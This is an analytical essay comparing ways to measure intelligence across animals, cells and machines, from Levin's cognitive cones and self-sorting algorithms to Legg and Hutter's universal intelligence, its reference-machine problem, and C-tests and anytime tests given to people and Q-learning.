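Levin's definition of a goal suggests a test in which an experimenter deletes the agent's list of landowners and sees whether the agent rebuilds it. Rebuilding it would be decent evidence of a goal lasting minutes or days, but the test can't show that anything has a goal for 2100. With people, we rely on what they say about the future and what they do now. The agent can produce the same sort of evidence, but people disagree about whether to accept it.

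The same problem arises with animals, where no language is involved. An Arctic tern flies from the Arctic to the Antarctic every year. Its cone is nearly as wide as the planet if it is aiming for the Antarctic, but may be quite small if it responds to day length and local cues as they come. The flight could look the same either way, so a classification that seems to be about behaviour depends on the mechanism behind it.

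The cone has been of some use in biology, where Levin applies it to cells. Cells in a healthy body cooperate to maintain organs for decades. A cancer cell, cut off from the electrical signals of its neighbours, pursues only its own growth, so its cone has shrunk. Levin infers that changing the electrical communication between cells should trigger or suppress cancer. He cites experiments on tadpoles in which changing the voltage of some cells made genetically normal pigment cells behave like a spreading cancer. If the idea of a shrinking cone helped anyone find this striking result, that counts in the idea's favour. But the result is about voltage, and a biologist could accept it without using the idea of a cone.

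### Whose effort counts

Levin argues that experiments, not philosophy, should decide where a system belongs on the axis of persuadability. The right place is the one that lets us predict and control the system best with the least knowledge and effort. For example, a pigeon can be taught to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Doing this by controlling its neurons one by one is far beyond current technology, but a trainer can do it by giving rewards, without knowing how the brain works. By the same reasoning, researchers tried treating gene networks as things that might learn, and found in computer models that some of them show simple forms of learning.

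This makes the axis practical, but it also makes it depend on humans, because it measures the effort of human experimenters. A species that nobody knows how to reward would look untrainable. Levin accepts that such estimates depend on the observer. A system could therefore move along the axis because we learned something, even if the system itself hadn't changed.

A single system can also occupy several positions on Levin's axis at once. Engineers can change a language model's behaviour by editing its internal numbers, giving it a new objective, rewarding some of its answers, or explaining why an answer was wrong. One sentence may be enough to make the model reverse an essay's conclusion, while improving its spelling may take new training. Levin reserves the far end of the axis for systems that understand arguments and aren't "merely triggered by signals". I don't see how we could use the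 axis alone to tell whether a model that changes its answer has understood an argument or only reacted to a signal.

*There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, a 2023 paper that also uses the persuadability spectrum, treats overestimating a system's agency as no worse than underestimating it, because both errors make dealing with the system less effective. That seems reasonable for a biologist choosing the next experiment, but less convincing for someone relying on a chatbot's promise to remember an appointment.

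Levin and Sloman also seem to disagree about whether there are gaps between kinds of minds. Levin holds that cognition is a continuum, since no parent without "true" cognition ever had a child with it, and since engineers can build hybrids with any proportion of living cells and robotics. This works well as an argument against a single dividing line, which Sloman also rejects, but it doesn't show that there are no gaps. A robot could gain living cells one at a time and still acquire the ability to store an instruction all at once, just as the addition program acquired carrying. Levin also writes of "great transitions" in cognitive capacity, so the disagreement may be mostly one of emphasis.

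### Sorting algorithms that appear to take detours

Levin's group has tested these ideas on some of the simplest programs in computer science. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied three standard methods of putting a list of numbers in order, to see whether these could handle obstacles that nobody had designed them for. The group defines intelligence as skill at reaching a goal despite obstacles.

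Normally one central program moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues gave each number, or "cell", its own copy of a rule. Under bubble sort, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. Under insertion sort, a cell moves left past a larger neighbour, but only once all the cells to its left are in order. Under selection sort, a cell has a target position, at first the far left, and takes it if the cell there is larger. The team "froze" up to three cells in a list of 100. Some frozen cells could not start a move but could be moved by others, and some could not move at all.

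The cell-based versions left fewer numbers out of order than the traditional versions. The best rule depended on the type of damage. With three frozen cells that other cells could push, bubble sort left an average of 2.6 errors and selection sort left 13.2. With three frozen cells that could not move at all, bubble sort left 5.4 and selection sort left 2.9.

The more surprising claim is that the programs show "delayed gratification", meaning that they move away from the goal in order to get closer later. Zhang and colleagues measured progress by sortedness, the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell on their left. If sortedness falls and then rises, the score is

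D = (rise − fall) / fall

so a fall of 2 points followed by a rise of 5 gives 1.5. For cell-based bubble sort, the average score was 0.24 with no frozen cells and rose steadily to 0.37 with three. For insertion sort it rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and selection sort showed no clear trend. A program that wandered at random would also sometimes go backwards, but it would have no reason to do so more often when there were more obstacles. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in response to damage, though no step in either rule checks for damage or progress.

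The backtracking disappears, however, under another natural measure of progress. In the list 3, 5, 1, 4, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in ascending order. Bubble sort may swap the 5 and the 1, which gives 3, 1, 5, 4. Now only one pair is in order, so sortedness has fallen. We could instead count every pair of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. There were three such pairs before the swap (3 and 1, 5 and 1, 5 and 4) and two after it. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always removes exactly one wrong pair. Bubble and insertion cells make only this kind of move, with or without frozen cells, so by this measure they never backtrack. The study's figures are consistent with this. A shuffled list of 100 numbers has 2,475 wrong pairs on average, and the two methods needed about 2,449 and 2,483 swaps.

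Zhang and colleagues could correctly reply that a dog walking around a fence to reach food doesn't go backwards either, if we measure distance along the open path. But there is good reason to measure in a straight line for a dog, because it can see the food through the fence and is tempted to push towards it. It is hard to find a similar reason for preferring sortedness to the number of wrong pairs. The increase from 0.24 to 0.37 is probably real, but it may show only that frozen cells change the order in which the swaps happen.

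The team also mixed cells that followed different rules. The mixed lists still sorted themselves, and while they did, cells with the same rule tended to end up side by side, though no cell could detect another's rule. At the start, about half the cells had a left-hand neighbour of the same type. That share peaked at 0.72 for bubble and selection, 0.69 for selection and insertion, and 0.65 for bubble and insertion. The right baseline for these peaks is the controls, in which the two "types" actually followed the same rule and the share peaked at 0.65, 0.57 and 0.61. Compared with the controls, the clustering is statistically clear but fairly small.

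Zhang and colleagues suggest a mundane cause: selection cells travel faster and arrive together. To check, they used lists with ten copies of each number, so that clusters could remain once the list was sorted. Clusters remained in the two mixtures that included selection sort, at 0.65 and 0.70, as they would if this explanation were right. The paper describes both figures as higher than the earlier peaks, but 0.65 is lower than the earlier peak of 0.72.

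There is little outside criticism of the study. On the forum Hacker News, in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim relays an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall. Hall argues that once each number makes its own moves, the researchers are no longer studying the original algorithm, and that people have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complicated patterns. This is a fair objection to treating the clustering as a hidden property of textbook sorting. It doesn't affect the backtracking, which Zhang and colleagues also found in the traditional versions.

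### An atlas with data in it

In *Mapping Intelligence*, Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues identify a trade-off between covering many kinds of minds and having data on them, which also applies to Levin's diagram. They compare two existing charts. The first places a wide range of minds by how human-like and how conscious they are, but isn't based on measurements. The second uses test results for physical and social skills, but covers only children, chimpanzees and orangutans. They want an atlas with the range of the first and the data of the second.

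The atlas would need an inventory of systems, a catalogue of behavioural tests and a store of results. The systems would include animals, plants, software, companies, swarms, people with technological aids, extinct species and, for theoretical purposes, imaginary minds. Bhatnagar and colleagues leave the list of abilities open, so users would build their own dimensions from the observations, combine or split them, and compare them with other facts such as body size or computing cost. The atlas should state any assumptions behind a measurement as openly as possible.

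Leaving the dimensions open avoids relying on a list of human traits, which is a problem in other broad schemes. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) divides intelligence into acting rationally now, learning over a lifetime, and a "full-spectrum" level that adds language, feelings, education and other things found in humans. Rosenbloom admits that such a list is somewhat ad hoc. Sloman's divisions and Levin's cones depend less on people. A cone is measured in metres and seconds rather than test performance, so it can be drawn for a tick or a piece of tissue that has no test scores.

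There is no agreed way to draw the cones. If two laboratories drew different cones for the same dog, neither would have a standard procedure to repeat. METR's human hours have many faults, but another team can check them by timing more people and running the models again.

In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) start from Levin's continuum and argue that it needs to be supplemented with measurement. They propose testing AI systems repeatedly under varied conditions, checking that the results are reliable, and reporting a profile. The profile would include, for example, whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it into a mistake. These are useful things to know about a chatbot, and it is clear how one might measure them. But most of the profile makes no sense for a bacterium, so it applies to a narrower range of systems than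 Levin's continuum does.

Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that few sets of tests work across species, or even across AI systems. Researchers have since given some animal tests to software agents, and those results would fill a few of the gaps. For now, an atlas's pages for a dog and a language-model agent could both be full of results but have almost no tests in common.

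## Universal intelligence: one score over all computable environments

A dog and a language-model agent share almost no tests, so one drastic way to compare them is to test both on everything. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define a score that does this in theory. After comparing some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, they settled on the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they included every environment that a computer program could simulate. Their formula contains no list of human abilities, tasks designed for people or human test results.

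### Reward, complexity and weight

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The formula has the same form as Hernández-Orallo's average score, with all computable environments as the items and 2^−K(μ) as the weight of each.

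In one simple environment, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar each time it is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, and no agent can expect to do better. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count of the results will overtake one that doesn't. An environment can be random like this, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.

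Adding up rewards requires deciding how much early success counts. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the steady agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How much early success counts then depends on when each environment gives rewards.

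An environment's weight is the chance that a run of coin flips would spell out its shortest program, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Because no valid program is the beginning of another, a run of flips can spell out at most one of them, so the weights sum to at most 1.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Expecting 10 is a good policy only if simple patterns are more common than complicated ones, and the weights make them so. (Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment that pays the maximum whatever the agent does is easy, however long its program, and later researchers defined difficulty by the policies that succeed.)

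Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no algorithm can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter instead argue informally about how some simple agents would rank. An agent that acts at random should score very low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, should also score very low, because it can only play chess and the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe. A simple learner, much like the fifty-line program that did so badly on human tests, should beat both. It records which action led to the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action.

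An agent that plans should score higher still. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down. Over two turns, climbing and then sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will usually rest.

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights them by the same 2^−K(μ), and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter thought a person might not score that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

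To apply the formula to an animal, people would still have to choose the equipment. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so the same rat could get different scores in the same environment depending on which sense the equipment uses.

### Why the weights can't all be equal

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, although that would seem more neutral, because any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity. Equal weights are possible with a finite number of environments, but the score may then not distinguish between agents at all.

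A small game shows why. In each of three rounds, one of two buttons wins a point, so there are eight possible sequences of winning buttons. One agent always presses the left button. The other starts with the left button and then presses whichever button won the previous round. Both agents average exactly 1.5 points over the eight sequences, as would any other agent. This is because for every sequence in which the last winning button wins again, another is identical up to that point, but the other button wins instead.

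Suppose we instead give a quarter of the weight to each of the two simplest sequences, left every time and right every time, and divide the other half equally among the remaining six. The agent that learns now averages 1.83 points, and the one that always presses left still averages 1.5. Learning helps only when the weights favour environments in which past events help predict future ones.

This is a no-free-lunch result, named after a 1997 theorem by Wolpert and Macready about search methods. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version for agents in finite environments that never return to an earlier state. If all environments of the same size have the same weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs environments that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. The agent can visit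 that state only once, so it cannot learn from experience which of the two environments it is in.

Some critics cite the no-free-lunch theorem against Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because their measure weights environments unequally. But in Hibbard's setting, all differences between agents' scores come from the unequal weights, so the measure needs a good justification for the particular weights it uses. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the weights depend on the reference machine, the universal computer used to measure program length.

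### Reversing a ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, "forest" and "desert". Agent A earns 0.9 in the forest and 0.1 in the desert, and agent B earns the reverse. On one reference machine, the forest has a complexity of 2 bits and the desert 10. On another, the forest has 10 and the desert 2.

| Reference machine | Weight of forest | Weight of desert | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
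| Shorter program for the forest | 1/4 | 1/1,024 | 0.225 | 0.026 |
| Shorter program for the desert | 1/1,024 | 1/4 | 0.026 | 0.225 |

Although neither agent changes, A appears nearly nine times as intelligent as B on the first machine, and B appears nearly nine times as intelligent as A on the second.

The length of the translator between two machines still limits how much an environment's complexity can differ between them, but the environment's weight depends exponentially on that complexity. A difference of 8 bits changes a weight by a factor of 256, and a translator of 300 bits allows a factor of up to 2^300. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

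Hibbard showed how bad the effect can be without such a restriction. For any environment, such as chess, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" simulates it. Every other useful program on this machine starts with eleven zeros, so all the other environments together have less than a thousandth of the weight. An agent's universal intelligence is then almost exactly half its reward at chess. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter expected to score very low, would score close to the maximum.

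Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their simplest construction depends only on an agent's first action. Suppose AIXI, set up with an ordinary reference machine, begins by moving left. We can define an environment that never gives any reward if the first move is left, and always gives the maximum reward otherwise, then choose a reference machine for the measure that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99. If the environment instead rewards doing nothing, an agent that never does anything gets a nearly perfect score.

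Leike and Hutter also found that AIXI can behave very badly with a poorly chosen reference machine. They give a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An agent that follows the routine never sees evidence against this possibility, so it has no reason to try anything else unless the routine already brings almost no reward. When rewarded for predicting the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, AIXI could get stuck on a routine that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

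The choice of machine matters more for action than for prediction because an agent doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. A system that only predicts sees the right answer whatever it predicted, so a poor choice of machine causes a limited number of extra mistakes.

The theorem refutes the claim that the score is objective no matter which machine we use. But the machines in the proofs are as contrived as one with a very short command for printing *Hamlet*, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary machines give ordinary agents very different scores. The measure could still be useful if there were a good reason to rule out such contrived machines.

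### Looking for a natural machine

One option is to use the simplest universal machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also mentions choosing the machine with the fewest states. This would exclude most contrived machines, but counting states requires first choosing a type of machine. It is also unclear why the simplest machine should give the best weights for measuring intelligence.

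Markus Müller tried to base the choice of reference machine on how easily machines can simulate one another. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he supposed that each machine turns into another with a probability that depends on the length of the translator between them, and looked for a stable long-run distribution. Machines that others can easily simulate would have received high probability, but he proved that no stable distribution exists.

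Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that we would then have to choose the standard machine. By their figures, if a machine makes AIXI keep to a fixed routine unless it expects less than 1 per cent of the maximum reward, that machine needs only 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends mainly on how complicated the routine and the ordinary machine are. A rule against long translators might therefore exclude machines that favour elaborate routines but still allow one that favours doing nothing.

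Hibbard prefers an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic. People describe the physical world largely in numbers, so short programs in such a language should produce environments somewhat like our own. This seems the most sensible choice for predicting how well an agent will do in the real world. But Hibbard admits that any definition of intelligence rests on intuitions people develop by using their minds in the physical world. Those intuitions influence Legg and Hutter's measure through the weights it gives to environments, even though no human takes the test.

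*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) avoids choosing a programming language by using the agent's environment as the reference machine. The environment can run any program, and the agent is a computation inside it. This is a natural choice for studying agents in one particular world, but it is less helpful for a score over all possible worlds, because people would still have to decide which world to use as the reference machine.

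### The influence of very simple environments

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the measure would give most environments very little influence. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. The cutoff depends on the machine, but there always is one, because the weights add up to at most 1 and so a finite number of environments must account for all but a tiny part of the total.

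In the forest and desert example, agent B's 0.9 in the more complex environment added less than 0.001 to its overall score. B would need to do equally well in 256 environments of that complexity to gain as much as it would from a 0.9 in one environment with a complexity of 2 bits. Hibbard observes that a few lucky early moves in very simple environments could outweigh good decisions in very difficult ones.

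He also questions whether the preference for simple explanations justifies these weights. Preferring short programs makes sense when the programs are answers, but in Legg and Hutter's measure they are questions, and longer programs tend to pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. This objection is strong if the score is meant to measure how hard a problem an agent can solve. It is weaker if the score is meant to measure how well an agent uses evidence, since the no-free-lunch results show that the weights have to favour some kind of regularity.

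Hibbard's solution is to set a minimum and a maximum program length. This leaves a finite set of environments, so the designer can give the complex ones as much weight as the simple ones, or more. But the designer has to choose the two limits, and agents whose performance differs only in environments beyond the maximum will get the same score.

### Environments as voters

Alexander instead compares agents without adding up rewards. He treats each environment as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more in it, or for a tie. A lead of 10,000 points counts the same as a lead of 0.00001, because multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a constant doesn't change the problem it poses.

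It is difficult to turn the votes into a result. We can't use a simple majority, since infinitely many environments may vote for each agent. For a finite number of voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that any rule meeting certain reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. A single environment would be a poor test of intelligence, because an agent that ignored everything it observed could tie with a successful agent by replaying that agent's recorded moves.

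With infinitely many voters, Alexander can avoid a dictator by using an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of voters are winning blocs. It has to satisfy four rules:

- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- Adding voters to a winning bloc gives another winning bloc.
- The voters who belong to both of two winning blocs also form a winning bloc.
- For any set of voters, either that set or everyone outside it is a winning bloc.

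An ultrafilter is "free" if no single voter is a winning bloc. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A earns more form a winning bloc. These rules guarantee that every comparison has exactly one result, and that if A is more intelligent than B and B is more intelligent than C, then A is more intelligent than C.

Alexander uses the definition to prove theorems about agents. One theorem concerns "teams" of two agents, where a team acts as one member if its first observation is an even number and as the other if it is odd. If each member of one team is more intelligent than the corresponding member of another, the first team is more intelligent. Alexander doubts that anyone will prove interesting theorems of this kind about Legg and Hutter's measure.

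Simple environments no longer dominate, but the rules imply that a free ultrafilter disregards any finite set of voters. Every test that anyone could carry out covers a finite number of environments, so no test result could ever affect the comparison. Mathematicians have also proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one. Alexander accepts that the method is useless for concrete calculations. Alexander also accepts that a different ultrafilter may rank the same agents differently, so the comparison still depends on an arbitrary choice, now of an ultrafilter rather than a machine.

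### An approximation that runs on a computer

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the original definition into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. The test avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity by generating programs at random, bit by bit. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of appearing, so shorter programs appear more often and the test needs no further weighting. An agent's score is its average reward over the sampled programs.

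Legg and Veness used BF as the reference machine, a programming language with only eight symbols in which valid programs are easy to generate. The program ",.." reads one of the agent's actions and writes it out twice, first as the reward and then as the observation. An agent in that environment only has to find the action with the highest number. Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces random symbols, and discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They also ran each program a second time with the sign of its rewards reversed, so an agent acting at random would score zero.

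They tested six agents. Random chose actions at random. Freq recorded the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Q(0) estimated the long-term value of each action after each observation, and Q(λ) also gave credit to earlier actions that led to a reward. HLQ(λ) was a version of Q(λ) that adjusted its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, a rough approximation of AIXI, built a model of its environment and simulated possible futures before acting.

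With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents finished in that order, from Random at the bottom to MC-AIXI at the top. With fewer rounds the scores fell, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model took longer to learn. The order of the other agents stayed the same. The ranking therefore depends on the number of rounds and the reference machine, both of which the tester has to choose.

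The score also changed when a single agent was modified. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations before each action consistently raised its score. Letting it consider more of its recent history seemed to help only up to a point, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure. An engineer could use such results to decide which part of an agent to improve.

The ranking is what most researchers would have predicted, which is encouraging but not very strong evidence that the test works. Correctly predicting something surprising as well would have been stronger evidence. Legg and Veness got similar results when they changed the number of symbols, the order of the outputs and the limit on computation, but all these variants were close relatives of BF. They acknowledge that a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour logical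 agents. They had tried only one reference machine, and took some comfort in its being the first one they picked.

They also expected the choice of machine to matter less for very capable agents that can first practise on sample environments. This is plausible, since an agent would soon learn from practice which first move leads to zero reward forever, and AIXI gets no practice in Leike and Hutter's proofs. But the test would then partly measure how well an agent learns the tester's preferences. All six agents were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how a person or a crow would compare. Other researchers have given related tests to people.

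### What a single number leaves out

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviewed six kinds of definition, looking for one that allows fair comparisons between people and AI systems. Chen treats Legg and Hutter's definition as a form of adaptation to environments, and praises this approach for its simplicity but finds it too broad, because a virus that infects several species might count as intelligent, as might a tardigrade, a tiny animal that survives freezing. Chen also objects that adaptation doesn't account for planning, and that nobody can add up results over every possible environment.

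The objection that universal intelligence is too broad isn't very damaging, since the measure is meant for arbitrary minds. A virus can have a low score, and a tardigrade's ability to survive freezing wouldn't help it in the coin game. The objection about planning may apply to some accounts of adaptation, but Legg and Hutter's formula counts future rewards, so an agent that looks ahead does better on the slide. Chen is right that the sum can't be computed. Legg and Veness's sampling reduces this problem but leaves the result dependent on BF.

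Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. This might be easier to test, but a tester would still need to decide which predictions to ask for and how much each one counts. Combining the results into a single score would raise the same problem of choosing weights.

Agents with entirely different abilities can also get the same score. Suppose one environment has a complexity of 3 bits and rewards remembering an early observation, while two others have a complexity of 4 bits and reward planning. An agent that earns 1 in the memory environment and nothing in the others scores 1/8. An agent that earns 1 in each planning environment and nothing in the memory environment scores 1/16 + 1/16, which is also 1/8. Someone who needs an agent to plan a delivery route could not tell from the scores which one to choose.

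## Computation-based tests given to people and machines

Legg and Veness tested only programs, but Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues have given related tests to people, starting with the C-test, which dates from the late 1990s.

### Letter sequences rated by a calculation

The C-test looks like part of an IQ test. The subject sees the start of a sequence of letters and has to continue it. One item is a, d, g, j. The answer is m, because each letter is three places after the one before. A harder item is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because every second letter moves forward two places (a, c, e, g) while the letters in between move backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x).

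What distinguishes the C-test from an IQ test is the source of its difficulty ratings. As Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, explains, the first item has a difficulty of 9 and the second a difficulty of 12, and both figures come from a calculation about programs. The unit is Levin's Kt, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p in bits) + log₂(steps p takes), over all programs p that print x

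Suppose a 10-bit program prints a sequence in 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program prints it in 8. The first scores 10 + 10 = 20 and the second 15 + 3 = 18, so if no other program does better, the sequence's rating is 18. Including the running time also makes the measure computable. No algorithm can calculate K, because there is no way to tell in general whether a short program that is still running will eventually print the sequence. With Kt, a program that has run for more than 2^18 steps can no longer score below 18, so the search can abandon it.

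Any sequence has many possible continuations, and two of them may be about equally simple. According to *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), the test therefore uses only sequences with no other pattern about as simple as the shortest one. This makes the intended answer fairly clear and reduces, but doesn't remove, the influence of the reference machine.

The score is

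I(π) = Σ h^e · (share of the items of difficulty h that π gets right)

where the sum runs over the difficulties h, and the designer chooses e. Someone who gets everything right at difficulty 8, half at 10 and nothing at 12 scores 1.5 if e is 0, and 8 + 5 = 13 if e is 1. In Legg and Hutter's sum, by contrast, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, finds it more natural to give hard problems at least as much weight as easy ones. With equal weights, a subject who can manage twice the difficulty gets about twice the score.

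When people took the test, their success fell as the difficulty rose from 7 to 14, and their scores correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. These preliminary results were encouraging. The difficulty ratings came from a calculation about programs and used no human data, yet they predicted which puzzles people would find hard.

The C-test's items still assume that the subject is human, or at least knows the alphabet. To a subject that doesn't, the letters a, d, g and j are four unrelated shapes. The test also shares a weakness with the IQ tests it resembles, which a fairly simple program can pass. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test measures at most a part of intelligence.

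### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's next design replaces letters with the loop of observations, actions and rewards, so it needs no language. In one of their examples, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button. They wanted a test for any subject, living or artificial, of any speed or ability. The test is adaptive, meaning it adjusts the complexity of the environments to the subject's level. It is called "anytime" because the tester can stop at any moment and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test goes on.

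The design starts from Legg and Hutter's sum but restricts which environments count. Many short programs ignore what the agent does, so they give every agent the same reward and can't be used to tell agents apart. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require environments to be reward-sensitive, meaning that whatever the agent has done so far, at least two courses of action over the next n steps must lead to different total rewards. This excludes environments of the kind Leike and Hutter used, where one wrong move permanently ends all reward. It would also exclude draughts, because a player can reach a position where every move loses. Draughts would qualify if losing after 45 moves scored more than losing after 25.

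The complexity of an environment is the length of its program plus the logarithm of the longest time the program takes to respond, so a short program with very long delays doesn't count as simple.

A harder problem is that a complex program doesn't guarantee a complex experience for the agent. Suppose an environment with two buttons does something interesting only after one particular sequence of ten presses. An agent pressing at random has one chance in 1,024 of producing that sequence in its first ten presses, and otherwise it will see something very simple. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe conclude that environments typically appear much simpler to agents than they are.

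### Twenty people and Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) used a simplified version of the test that had a fixed length, didn't adapt to the subject and ignored speed. They gave it to 20 people from a university department (PhD students, researchers and teachers aged 20 to 50) and to Q-learning, an algorithm that stores its reward estimates in a table and is labelled Q(0) in Legg and Veness's test.

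The test used seven small worlds of three to nine cells. In each world the subject could stay in its cell or move to certain others. Two characters also moved around, with Good leaving positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil leaving negative ones. Both repeated the same fixed list of moves. The subject could see the whole world but had to work out which character was which. An agent moving at random would get an average reward of zero.

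The test ran for 20 steps in the smallest world and 80 in the largest. All the worlds together took 350 steps, or a little over 20 minutes at the team's estimate of four seconds a step. The team generated 20 versions of the test and gave each version to one person and to the Q-learning algorithm.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
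| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

Q-learning did slightly better than people, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .506). If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. They may still have differed, since the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from people being ahead by about 0.05 to Q-learning being ahead by about 0.09. The number of cells made no significant difference to how well either did.

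Both people and Q-learning earned less reward as complexity rose. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity by running the characters' list of moves through a standard compression program, which for example reduced one list of 26 moves to a length of 19. The correlations were modest, with complexity accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in people's rewards and 20 per cent in Q-learning's. For Q-learning the correlation was significant at every world size, but for people it was clearly significant only in the worlds with three and six cells.

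The correlations may partly reflect how often the subject saw the pattern. Longer lists tend to have longer compressed forms, and the subject sees them fewer times. In the largest world, an average list of about nine moves repeats roughly nine times in 80 steps, but a list of 27 moves repeats only about three times. Any learner would do worse with fewer repetitions, even if the longer list were no more intricate.

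### Why the scores came out level

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university lecturer. They offered several explanations.

Some limitations concern the comparison itself. The team had tuned Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations on similar worlds, for 1,000 sessions each, but gave the people no comparable preparation. Q-learning also started every world with an empty table, while people couldn't erase their memory of the previous world. It isn't clear whether this helped or hurt them, because a person may learn from the first world how the game works but may also expect the second to resemble it. The team thought this carried-over memory might explain why people's rewards followed complexity less closely.

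The worlds used in the test may also help explain the result. Good and Evil never reacted to the subject or to each other, although the original design allowed any computable behaviour. The sample was small, and longer sessions in more complex worlds might have produced different results. But the team doubted that such sessions would favour people, who already found some of the most complex patterns very difficult, while Q-learning usually improves with more steps.

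The team considered the choice of environments the most fundamental explanation. A distribution that favours short programs mostly produces simple patterns, and even the complex environments offer little to interact with. The way Q-learning works supports this explanation. It treats every arrangement of the characters as unrelated to every other, and a world with nine cells allows several hundred arrangements, far more than it could try in 80 steps. It can still do well because the characters keep repeating one route, so the same few arrangements recur. People have little chance to benefit from their ability to explain what Good is doing or to apply knowledge from elsewhere.

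These explanations are plausible, but the team distrusted the test mainly because the result seemed wrong. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis on the same experiment, sets out to check whether the measured difference between people and machines matches the expected one. The experiment used no list of human abilities and no human unit, yet the team relied on beliefs about humans to judge whether the test had worked. This seems hard to avoid entirely, because a new test has to be checked against some known cases. The danger is that designers could keep changing the environments until people scored higher than machines.

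One could also accept the result. Q-learning may be about as good as people at following simple repeated patterns in small worlds, just as a calculator is better than people at multiplication, but it would be a mistake to call that ability general intelligence.

### Adding other agents

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted environments that more often reward social skills, quick reactions and knowledge built up over time, so they proposed filling the environments with other agents. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* lists the resulting proposal, the Darwin–Wallace distribution, as a more realistic basis for choosing environments. It is named after the two naturalists who proposed natural selection.

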